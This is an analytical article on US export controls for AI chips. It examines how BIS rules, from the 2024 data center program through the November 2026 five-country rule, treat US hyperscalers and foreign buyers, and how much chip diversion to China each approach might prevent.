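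The comparison has limits, because Super Micro sells servers, so a large fraudulent order would have looked like a good sale. An employee at a hyperscaler would have to remove hardware, and if customers were using it, somebody would probably notice within minutes. It would be easier to take spare parts, servers awaiting installation, or chips logged as broken. At about $30,000 per chip, the price quoted in ChinaTalk, fifty chips would be worth $1.5 million. A hyperscaler could plausibly lose dozens of chips this way, but is unlikely to lose thousands.

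Retired hardware could involve many more chips. Hyperscalers replace their chips as better ones come out, and the old ones can stay under export control for years. NVIDIA launched the A100 in 2020, and its TPP of 4,992 still puts it just inside the top tier of control. If a hyperscaler sells thousands of A100s to a recycler, they enter the same resale market that smugglers buy from. The hyperscaler risks little if the recycler later diverts the chips, as long as it had no reason to suspect the recycler, so the threat of losing its large future business no longer gives it a strong reason to prevent diversion.

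The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. Morrison Foerster reads its license requirement as covering transfers within the five high-risk countries as well as shipments to them, so a hyperscaler in Malaysia would need a license to sell old AI chips to a Malaysian recycler. The same sale within Germany generally would not need one. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced, would have required more of approved companies. CSIS counts 19 requirements, including staff vetting and procedures for disposing of hardware.

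Hyperscalers also don't own every building they use. A landlord may control the gates, guards and loading dock, and a local partner may employ the technicians. On ChinaTalk, Goodrich gave an example from Malaysia that he called a red flag. YTL Power was building a data center for a large group of NVIDIA chips, while GDS, a Chinese data center company, was operating another site across the street with the same partner. YTL is not a hyperscaler, and Goodrich did not allege that any chips had gone missing, but a hyperscaler that leased space from such a partner would have to ask who else had access to that space.

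A hyperscaler that runs short of capacity may rent servers from a neocloud, as Microsoft has from CoreWeave. The neocloud owns the servers, employs the people who maintain them and decides what happens to the hardware afterwards. A long contract with Microsoft gives the neocloud a good reason to prevent diversion, but it loses that reason when the contract ends.

A rule based on headquarters could also be hard to apply to this arrangement. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the exclusion for the five countries depends on whether the "ultimate consignee or end user" is a US company. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud buys chips and rents all of them to Microsoft. If Microsoft is treated as the end user, the neocloud would benefit from Microsoft's reputation even though Microsoft doesn't control the chips.

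The exclusion also covers many more companies than the argument for hyperscalers supports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sets no minimum size. A tiny American trading company belongs in the last column of the table, although prosecutors can arrest its owners more easily. That helps somewhat, since Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Texas, but only after months of smuggling.

Even a hyperscaler that loses no chips can rent computing power to a Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers such cloud access "more than sufficient" for training the most advanced AI models.

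### What happens to total diversion

If hyperscalers are safer, moving chips to them from riskier buyers should reduce diversion. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that under the AI Diffusion Rule chips would shift to US hyperscalers operating overseas or back to the United States. BIS never enforced the rule, so this prediction remains untested.

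Suppose that a group of countries buys a million AI chips. US hyperscalers hold 600,000 of them and lose 0.1 percent, while unvetted foreign buyers hold 400,000 and lose 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the others in this example:

600,000 × 0.1% + 400,000 × 5% = 600 + 20,000 = 20,600 diverted chips

That is about 2 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025, so the example is at least in a realistic range.

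Now suppose that a new license requirement moves 300,000 chips from the foreign buyers to the hyperscalers and that both groups keep losing the same share:

900,000 × 0.1% + 100,000 × 5% = 900 + 5,000 = 5,900 diverted chips

Diversion falls by 14,700 chips, or 71 percent. According to CSIS, the AI Diffusion Rule had a related aim of reducing the surplus computing power around the world that could reach China.

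But this calculation doesn't account for smugglers trying other routes while demand for the chips remains. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attributes smuggling to growing Chinese demand and US restrictions. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes China's ability to get restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive". A smuggler who can no longer buy through a shell company in Malaysia could try one in a country where chips can be exported without a license, or register a company in Delaware.

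Suppose smugglers get 8,000 chips through other countries and 3,000 through small US-registered fronts. Total diversion is then 16,900 chips, and the policy prevents the diversion of 3,700 chips instead of 14,700, about three quarters fewer.

| Scenario | Lost by hyperscalers | Lost by foreign buyers | Obtained by new routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 600 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,600 |
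| 300,000 chips move to hyperscalers | 900 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,900 |
| The same move, but smugglers adapt | 900 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 16,900 |
| Smugglers adapt and hyperscalers lose 0.5% | 4,500 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 20,500 |

The last row shows how sensitive the result is to the hyperscalers' own losses. If those losses rose from one chip in a thousand to five in a thousand, the benefit would almost disappear. Hyperscalers might lose a larger share as they grow, because they would lease more buildings, use more local partners and operate more sites in risky places. CSIS warns that every new deployment is another opportunity for diversion, and that cloud companies choose locations for cheap power and financial incentives rather than for national security.

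How much diversion smugglers can replace is therefore crucial, and it is much harder to estimate than how much they divert now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* indicates roughly how much trade they would have to move. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $250,000 for an eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Smugglers might struggle to move that many through a new country quickly, since they would need new buyers, warehouses and freight companies.

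If a license requirement makes smuggled chips scarcer in China, their resale price rises, and any company willing to sell earns more. Some companies that were honest at the old price might then start selling. In the earlier illustration, if the gain doubled to $50 million, the chance of being caught would have to be 14 percent instead of 7 percent to deter the neocloud.

The Secretary of Commerce can respond by adding countries to the five. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and has threatened them with import restrictions and new license requirements. These measures should make it harder for smugglers to operate from any one new country for long, but BIS would have to act faster than it did with Megaspeed. Adding countries would not stop smugglers from using front companies registered in the United States.

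The example has so far assumed that licensing does nothing to reduce diversion from foreign buyers, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose instead that no chips move to hyperscalers, but vetting cuts the share of foreign buyers' chips that are diverted from 5 percent to 1 percent. Diversion would total 4,600 chips (600 from hyperscalers and 4,000 from foreign buyers), compared with 5,900 after moving 300,000 chips to hyperscalers. If smugglers again replaced three quarters of the chips they lost, the total would be 16,600, almost the same as the 16,900 in the table. On these numbers, vetting foreign buyers would reduce diversion about as much as moving most of their chips to hyperscalers, but BIS would have to prevent four fifths of the diversion from those buyers.

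## How did US rules treat the two kinds of buyer before November 2026?

Before November 2026, BIS enforced much the same rules for American and foreign cloud companies, unless the foreign company came from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Both kinds of company needed licenses for AI chips in the same countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have favored companies from the US and 18 allies, but BIS dropped it two days before anyone had to comply.

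### Approving data centers in advance

From late 2023, exporters needed a license to send AI chips to any customer in 45 countries, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. The countries included China and most of the Middle East. A large data center receives chips over many months, so applying for a license for each order makes it hard to plan.

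BIS offered an alternative in an October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). It already had a program for validated end users (VEUs), buyers it vets in advance that may then receive listed goods without a license for each shipment, but the program covered only China and India. The new Data Center VEU authorization covered data centers in any country where AI chips needed a license, except countries in Country Group D:5.

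The data center's owner could apply, or an exporter could apply for it. The application had to describe:

- the chips the data center wanted and why it needed them
- its ownership, and any ties to governments, armed forces or companies on the Entity List
- its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from naming them
- the security of its buildings and network, and which employees had access
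- how much computing power each of its planned uses required
- how it would keep Chinese equipment out of the building

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application together and could inspect the site before deciding. They also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances that the data center would use the chips safely. The rule did not offer American companies an easier process, so an American hyperscaler building in Saudi Arabia would have filed the same application as a Saudi company.

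A successful applicant received a letter listing the chips it could import and the conditions it had to meet. These could include a limit on the computing power it could provide to companies or countries of concern. The approval covered only named sites in one country. The data center needed separate permission to transfer the chips to another owner, even one nearby.

Every six months, it had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, with the date each arrived and who received it. It also had to list its customers and describe how they were using the computing power. Inspectors could have checked the chips on site against the inventory.

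BIS expected about ten applications. The list of approved companies it published with the rule contained only holders of the older authorization, such as Samsung's memory-chip factory in China. It is unclear whether BIS approved any data center before it rewrote the program three months later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world. It exempted some buyers and capped what others could get. BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it (preamble, FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

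#### Three groups of countries

The regulatory text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted the world into three groups:

- **Top tier.** The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. A company with both its headquarters and its data center in this group could buy AI chips without a license.
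- **Middle tier.** Almost every other country, from Poland and Switzerland to Malaysia and India. BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached a national cap, and then deny them.
- **Bottom tier.** Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS would normally deny licenses.

A company could get the exemption only if both its headquarters and the data center were in qualifying countries. A Dutch neocloud could have bought chips for a data center in Finland as freely as an American company could, after certifying once that it would not resell them to buyers outside the top tier without BIS's permission. A Malaysian company with a data center in Finland would have needed a license, though BIS would normally have granted it.

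#### Small orders and national caps

Buyers outside the bottom tier could also use an exception for small orders. It let each buyer import chips totaling 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Nobody examined the buyer in advance, but it had to certify that it was under the limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification.

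An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping an order of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. A smuggler could easily have stayed below that threshold. For example, the 400 A100s that Janford Realtor allegedly bought totaled about 2 million TPP.

BIS applied the annual limit to the ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But a smuggler who hid that ten shell companies had the same owner could have imported about 17,000 H100s a year through them, and each order would have looked small.

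Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a cap for each country of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get its cap raised to as much as twice that. All buyers using ordinary licenses in a country, including foreign companies, shared its cap, so a single large project could have used up most of it.

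#### Universal and national VEU status

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a VEU through the Data Center VEU program, which BIS split into two routes.

Only companies headquartered in the top tier could get *universal* status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier after a single approval. *National* status was also open to companies from the middle tier, but each approval covered only one country. Chips bought under either status did not count toward the country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that has its own allowance once it receives national status.

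Both routes had the same basic security conditions. An accredited assessor had to certify each year that the data center met the security standard for sensitive US government cloud services. The site needed guards or an intrusion alarm, and its server rooms could not have windows. The company also needed plans for protecting chips in transit and for detecting employees who might help a smuggler.

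The rule also covered data centers owned by one company and run by another. The owner of the chips applied for VEU status, but it had to identify everyone else involved in running the site and get signed assurances from them. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed VEU status too. A hyperscaler therefore couldn't have relied on its own reputation to get approval for a local partner that BIS had not examined.

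The table converts the limits into H100s. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same limits would cover fewer of them.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Open to | Limit | Counts toward the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Companies from the top and middle tiers | About 1,700 H100s a year | No |
| Ordinary license | Companies from the top and middle tiers | About 50,000 H100s for the whole country, or up to twice that with assurances | Yes |
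| National VEU | Companies from the top and middle tiers | About 40,000 H100s per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Universal VEU | Companies from the top tier | A percentage of the company's own computing power | No |

#### A US hyperscaler in Malaysia

Suppose a US hyperscaler owned a million H100s and wanted to build in Malaysia. It would have applied for universal status, and BIS aimed to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The hyperscaler would then have notified BIS 180 days before sending chips to the new site. Malaysia's government did not have to negotiate with the US government first, but the hyperscaler could have lost its right to operate in Malaysia if an existing arrangement between the two governments broke down.

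Three limits would have applied, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and the rule's text express from opposite directions, as shares to keep and shares to send away. If T is all the AI computing power that the company and its affiliates own:

- at least 0.50 × T had to stay in the United States
- at most 0.25 × T could be in the middle tier
- at most 0.07 × T could be in any one middle-tier country

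The hyperscaler with a million H100s had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could put 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, including Malaysia, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance. Once it reached the limit in Malaysia, it could send another 7,000 chips there only if it added 100,000 in total, half of them in the United States.

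It would have reported twice a year how many chips it had at each site, including those it had lost, damaged or sold. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another.

Since the limits under universal status were percentages, they were generous only to companies that were already very large. A US neocloud with 10,000 H100s could have put 700 in Malaysia, which is fewer than the small-order exception allowed. It would have done better with national status or an ordinary license. A large company from another top-tier country would have had one advantage over a large US company, because it didn't have to keep half its computing power at home.

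#### A Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wanted 20,000 H100s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. Using only the small-order exception, the company would have needed twelve years to get them all. An ordinary license could have covered the whole order but would have used 40 percent of Malaysia's cap. If other buyers had applied sooner and reached the cap, BIS would have refused the license.

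National status would have allowed it many more chips. By early 2026, an approved company could have had about 120,000 H100s in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the eventual limit at 320,000 advanced chips. That limit is more than four times what the hyperscaler in the example could have put in Malaysia and more than six times the national cap.

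But the Malaysian company would have had a harder time getting approved. Its approval depended on an arrangement between the Malaysian and US governments, which it could not negotiate itself. BIS set no 30-day target for its application and could add conditions based on the risks in the country. When it applied, the company had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it would prove that the chips were still in Malaysia. After that, it had to send BIS an updated customer list every six months. A universal VEU did not have to send its customer list.

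The rule favored American companies, but it also separated vetted foreign companies from unvetted ones and gave the vetted ones a large allowance. This makes sense if diversion is mostly a problem of unvetted buyers, as the known cases suggest. Even so, the Malaysian company needed the cooperation of two governments, while the hyperscaler needed the approval of only one.

### Why BIS dropped the rule

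On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

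The diplomatic complaint is understandable because the rule put Poland and Portugal, which are members of NATO and the European Union, in the same group as Malaysia. The announcement included no explanation of how BIS would prevent diversion in the middle tier without the rule's caps and security conditions. The same day, BIS issued guidance on spotting diversion, but guidance imposes no license requirement.

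BIS promised to formally repeal and replace the Diffusion Rule. Over the next year it did neither, so the rule stayed in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce most of it. This later caused much confusion.

In practice, exporters went back to the 2023 list of countries that required a license. Hyperscalers and local companies alike needed a license to bring AI chips into Saudi Arabia, but not into Malaysia. BIS decided applications case by case, without published caps or a deadline like the one for universal VEUs. The government linked some of the largest approvals to diplomatic deals, including those with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A company could no longer work out from the regulations how many chips it could buy.

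In January 2026, BIS adopted case-by-case review for chip exports to China, but only for chips below certain limits. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives those limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 was eligible. BIS also capped the volume and required outside testing. So in early 2026 a Chinese company could ask for H200s under published technical limits, while a company in the Gulf had no comparable published limits.

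### The draft of early 2026

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". It would have brought back licensing for AI chip exports to almost the entire world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

The conditions depended mainly on the number of chips. Alper and Nellis described them for Reuters from a document they had seen:

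- **Under 1,000 chips.** The buyer could avoid a license if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- **Up to 100,000 chips.** A foreign company would need its government to give assurances to the United States.
- **Up to 200,000 chips.** US export control officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more.** The foreign country might have to invest in US data centers or give security guarantees.

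The Fudan analysis says the United States would have required both investment and guarantees for the largest projects, whereas Reuters described the two requirements as alternatives.

Alper and Nellis specifically mention foreign companies when describing the 100,000-chip level, so it is unclear whether a US hyperscaler would have needed the same assurances for a data center abroad. But nothing in the press accounts suggests that the draft exempted companies headquartered in the US, as the rule BIS adopted in November did.

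The draft was more generous to large foreign buyers than the Diffusion Rule. A single company with its government's support could have bought 100,000 chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, an entire middle-tier country could have imported about that many H100s through ordinary licenses, even with its cap doubled. The draft was much stricter with close allies, whose companies would have gone from needing no license to needing one.

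For example, the Fudan analysis says that Nscale, a British company, planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, Nscale could have bought them for a site in Britain without a license. A rule based on headquarters would have to specify whether Nscale or Microsoft counted as the buyer. The draft did not have to, because its strictest conditions would have applied to a cluster of that size whoever owned it.

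Smugglers can get around a rule based on size by splitting their orders. The average transaction in the Singapore case involved about 22 servers, or only about 180 chips if each server held eight. To counter this, the draft called for monitoring small installations and limiting what the chips could do together. The limits might have made the chips less useful for training large models, but they would have depended on software that a determined buyer would try to remove.

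Saif Khan, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help address diversion to China. He also thought its license requirements were "overly broad" and might serve as leverage in negotiations with allies. The Commerce Department said publicly that its new rules would not resemble the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People familiar with the draft told Freifeld (2026) that the draft also seemed quite burdensome.

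Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to balance AI dominance against security. A serving official told Freifeld that the supposed rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

Three days later, the department launched the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies led by American firms to propose packages of chips, models and software for foreign customers. The program favors American sellers but does not require the company that ends up with the chips to be American, so it would not by itself move chips from foreign data centers to US hyperscalers.

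### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

Chinese companies were the only foreign buyers that BIS had consistently tried to treat differently, but in May 2026 officials in Washington began arguing about whether it had actually done so.

#### How the doubt arose

The headquarters test, which BIS introduced in November 2023, stopped a company such as Alibaba from simply buying AI chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule introduced a license requirement for every country, so BIS moved the part of the test that covered the most powerful chips into that requirement. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) describes the move. Less powerful AI chips stayed under the old provision.

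Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The old provision no longer covered the most powerful chips, and the new one was part of the rule that BIS had told its staff to ignore. Read literally, the rules still required a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia to get a license for the weaker chips but not for NVIDIA's best ones.

An anonymous memo dated May 29, 2026, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", made this argument and spread quickly through the government. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), in which it said that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule's new requirements had not affected it.

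#### Was there really a gap?

BIS maintains that there was never a gap. A BIS official told Hawkins that any company that shipped to Chinese subsidiaries without a license had broken the law. Some exporters evidently agreed, because they kept applying for licenses to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. An NVIDIA spokesperson called the gap a "social media story". NVIDIA could not have used it anyway, because the Commerce Department had imposed a separate license requirement on the company by letter, as Freifeld and Potkin reported. The firms that build NVIDIA's chips into servers sell most of the hardware, and according to the argument officials were discussing, they had no such letter.

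Other Trump officials and some export control specialists believed that these sales had been legal for about a year. The 2025 announcement partly supports this view, since it said that Kessler had told staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and made no exception for Chinese companies. The memo went further and claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had told a company in writing that it needed no license. The BIS official said this claim was false. The official said the agency was reviewing its records when asked whether it had confirmed the gap in any other written communication.

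BIS probably has the better legal argument. It never repealed the provision, and it is unlikely to have meant to restrict only the weaker chips. But an exporter could reasonably have concluded from the announcement that BIS would not enforce the provision, and BIS left the question unresolved for a year. A court might be reluctant to punish a company for relying on what the agency had said.

#### How many chips went through?

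Nobody has established that Chinese companies used the gap. Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales took place, while a chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the sales involved hundreds of thousands of chips. If the source was right, more chips may have reached Chinese companies this way than through smuggling in 2024, for which the best-known median estimate is 140,000. But the source's claim is one anonymous person's estimate, and the article does not explain its basis.

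The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called the guidance an admission of failure in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), citing a surge in orders from Southeast Asia and a line in the guidance that lets data centers keep using chips they already have. The surge is weak evidence, because companies of every nationality were expanding data centers there. The line about existing chips falls well short of an admission, but it is better evidence, since BIS would have had less reason to include it if it was sure that no such chips existed.

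A count of smuggled chips would not include those that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought openly in Malaysia, although they would give the company the same computing power. If the gap was real, smugglers' customers also had an easier way to get chips for a year, and low smuggling figures from that period would be weak evidence of how well BIS was enforcing its rules.

#### What the guidance changed

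In 2023, exporters needed a license under the original provision only if they knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent. They now face the Diffusion Rule's version, which has no such condition, so a seller can be liable even if the buyer deceived it, according to Hogan Lovells. Crowell & Moring therefore advises exporters to trace a customer's ownership to its ultimate parent and to consider voluntarily reporting past sales to BIS. The stricter rule makes a foreign company with a complicated ownership structure a riskier customer than Microsoft, even in a country where sales to either would otherwise need no license.

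Data centers got more lenient treatment, with legitimate operators allowed to keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". FDD wanted BIS to start cutting off Chinese companies' access to any chips they had bought unlawfully.

The guidance also left a related problem unresolved. After Huawei used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips from Taiwan's TSMC, BIS told chip factories in January 2025 to presume that the advanced chips they made needed an export license unless they had checked the customer carefully. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that these checks relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and lost their force when BIS stopped enforcing it. The BIS official quoted by Hawkins also denied that this gap existed. Warren asked for the agency's correspondence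 with chipmakers and noted that BIS still had not issued the replacement rule it promised more than a year earlier.

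## What does the November 2026 rule exempt US-headquartered companies from?

The rule exempts US-headquartered companies only from the new license requirement for bringing AI chips into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and someone reports the shipments to BIS. The exemption doesn't depend on the company's security, customers or track record.

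The exemption is also limited to those five countries. A US hyperscaler still needs a license to send AI chips to Saudi Arabia, as it has since 2023. It can ship the same chips to Malaysia without one, although BIS has just named Malaysia as a place from which chips are likely to be diverted.

### The new license requirement

Until November 19, 2026, most buyers in the five countries could import AI chips without a license, unless they had a Chinese parent. Now every buyer needs one unless the exclusion applies. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers AI chips and related software and technology, whether a company sends them to one of the five countries or transfers them within one. The firm adds that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, so a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia is covered even if it never enters the United States.

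BIS mentions no minimum order in its summary of the rule. It removed several of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, presumably including the one for small orders. It kept an exception for manufacturing, which may cover some Malaysian factories that package chips or assemble servers.

#### Why these five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives diversion as the reason, but describes the risk as "higher-than-normal" in the summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. A country's risk could easily be higher than normal without being unacceptable. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence. This omission matters most for Brazil and Indonesia, which hardly appear in the public smuggling cases.

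The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary lists no criteria for adding or removing a country. A foreign cloud company that starts building in a sixth country therefore can't be sure it will still be able to import chips freely when the building is ready. An American competitor in the same country has less to worry about, at least if BIS extends the exclusion along with the requirement.

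The new rule also leaves chip designers in countries with a license requirement fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip needs an export license, so a startup in Singapore may find it harder to get its own AI chip made in Taiwan.

#### How BIS will review applications

The rule's introduction specifies case-by-case review for licenses under its separate control on remote access, but it gives no review standard for the five countries. This is a large gap because the exemption gives companies little advantage if BIS approves nearly every application within a few weeks, but determines who can run a large AI data center in Malaysia if BIS usually refuses.

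The application form is a minor burden. BIS estimates in an unrelated notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes. An application for thousands of AI chips surely takes much longer to prepare, but the wait and the chance of refusal are likely to burden the buyer more than the paperwork does.

#### Shipments already on the way

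BIS put the rule on public display on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day grace period for certain shipments already en route. If the 30 days run from the effective date, the grace period ends on December 19. In earlier BIS rules, similar clauses covered goods already aboard a carrier under an actual order. If the same terms apply here, a server that a Singaporean company had paid for would need a license if it was still in a warehouse on November 19.

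The rule gives 90 days to data centers that were already renting a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. This period doesn't apply to pending chip sales, such as a delivery to a buyer in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending sales had 90 days to get licenses, so some exporters may think they have longer than they do.

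### How the exclusion works

According to BIS's summary, the five-country requirement does not apply to chips "destined to" companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Exporters still have to interpret each part of this exclusion.

#### Who has to be American

One delivery may involve several companies, including a manufacturer, a freight forwarder, a landlord, an operator and a customer. Morrison Foerster says the exclusion covers US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on license applications, defines the ultimate consignee as the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. They are often the same company, and neither can be a mere intermediary.

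The definitions should stop the simplest abuse, in which an American trading company takes delivery in Malaysia only to resell the servers. Such a company is an intermediary, so it shouldn't count as either. If it took delivery anyway and sold the servers to a Malaysian company, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need its own license.

The exemption is harder to interpret when the consignee and the end user are different companies and only one of them is American. Morrison Foerster's description uses the word "or", which suggests that one American company is enough. If so, an American owner could have a local company run its servers day to day without either of them applying for a license.

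#### How ownership counts

Like BIS's test for Chinese-owned buyers, the exclusion depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. That test requires a license if either headquarters is in China, while the exclusion exempts the company from the license requirement if either is in the United States.

A Singaporean group might run its American business through a subsidiary headquartered in Dallas. On a literal reading of the rule, the subsidiary could buy chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, but its parent could not. BIS may not have intended this, and it might refuse to treat a subsidiary as having its own headquarters. A Chinese group could not do the same, because the older test would still apply to its subsidiary.

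The summary also gives no test for where a company is headquartered. A company can be registered in Delaware, hold its board meetings in New York and have all its managers in Kuala Lumpur. The US Supreme Court held in 2010 that, for deciding which lawsuits federal courts can hear, a company's principal place of business is where its officers actually direct it. BIS could adopt a similar test so that a company with only a mailbox in Delaware wouldn't count as US-headquartered, but exporters would have to find out where their customers' managers work.

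Companies without a majority owner raise another problem. An American neocloud might belong 40 percent to a fund in Abu Dhabi, 35 percent to one in Singapore and 25 percent to its founders. It has no obvious ultimate parent, so it would probably qualify based on its own headquarters, even though foreign investors hold three quarters of it. The summary of the November rule gives no ownership threshold, whereas BIS's rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies applies once listed owners hold 50 percent or more. BIS has suspended the affiliates rule until January 10, 2027.

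#### What the seller reports

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly and implies that the exempt American company files them. Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which is often a different company. If Dell ships servers to a hyperscaler's data center in Malaysia, Dell would report. If the hyperscaler later moved the servers to its site in Thailand, it would be the reexporter and would report the move.

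The law firm's version is probably right, since duties under the EAR usually fall on whoever moves the goods. The buyer's exemption would then depend on the seller's paperwork. The exemption applies only if the reporting requirements are met, so a seller that forgets to file may have made an unlicensed export, and most export violations carry strict liability.

BIS's summary doesn't list what a report must contain. At a minimum, BIS presumably needs to know which chips were delivered, where, and to whom. Such reports would give it a list of chips to check against, which it lacked for most buyers in Malaysia before November. But a delivery report doesn't show that the chips are still there a year later. Under the Diffusion Rule, approved American companies would have reported twice a year on the chips at each site, including any they had lost or sold.

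A monthly report may also come too late to prevent diversion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth about $510 million went to China in roughly three weeks. At that speed, a diverter could finish before BIS received the first report.

### Four buyers in Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and many companies have built data centers there. Suppose four buyers each want 5,000 H100s for a site in Johor. At about $30,000 per chip, each order is worth $150 million.

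The hyperscaler's Malaysian subsidiary will receive the chips. Nobody needs a license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in the United States, and the server manufacturer reports the delivery. The hyperscaler can later sell some of the servers to another American company in Johor without a license, as long as it reports the transfer.

Three people founded the **new US neocloud** in Texas in September. It has rented space in Johor, has no customers yet, and has never owned an AI chip. If its headquarters really is in Texas, it gets the same treatment as the hyperscaler. The seller must still look into red flags, and a $150 million order from a three-month-old company raises several. But if the founders have plausible answers, the seller can ship the chips without any official examining the company. The hyperscaler could also sell its used servers to this company.

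**The Singaporean telecom company** needs a license, even for a data center in Singapore, because neither it nor its parent has its headquarters in the United States. It has operated for decades, publishes audited accounts and runs networks for its own government. An accredited assessor certifies its data centers every year. Its audits might help it get the license, but they don't exempt it from applying.

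If an American software company wants to use 5,000 chips in a Malaysian company's data center, whether the exclusion applies depends on who buys the servers. If the American company buys them and pays the Malaysian host to house them, the American company is probably both the ultimate consignee and the end user, so the exclusion should apply. If the host buys the servers and rents them out, the host receives them and the American customer only uses them over a network. The EAR defines an end user as someone who both receives and uses the goods, so the host probably needs a license.

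| Buyer | Meets the headquarters test? | Needs a license? | Does BIS examine it before delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Yes | No | No |
| New US neocloud | Yes, if managers really run it from Texas | No | No |
| Singaporean telecom company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local host, with servers the US customer owns | Probably, through the customer | Probably not | No |
| Local host that buys the servers itself | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

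In both versions of the last case, the same Malaysian company controls the building, so the risk that someone will carry servers out of it depends little on who buys them. The customer has more reason to monitor the servers if it owns them, but it may be 15,000 kilometers away.

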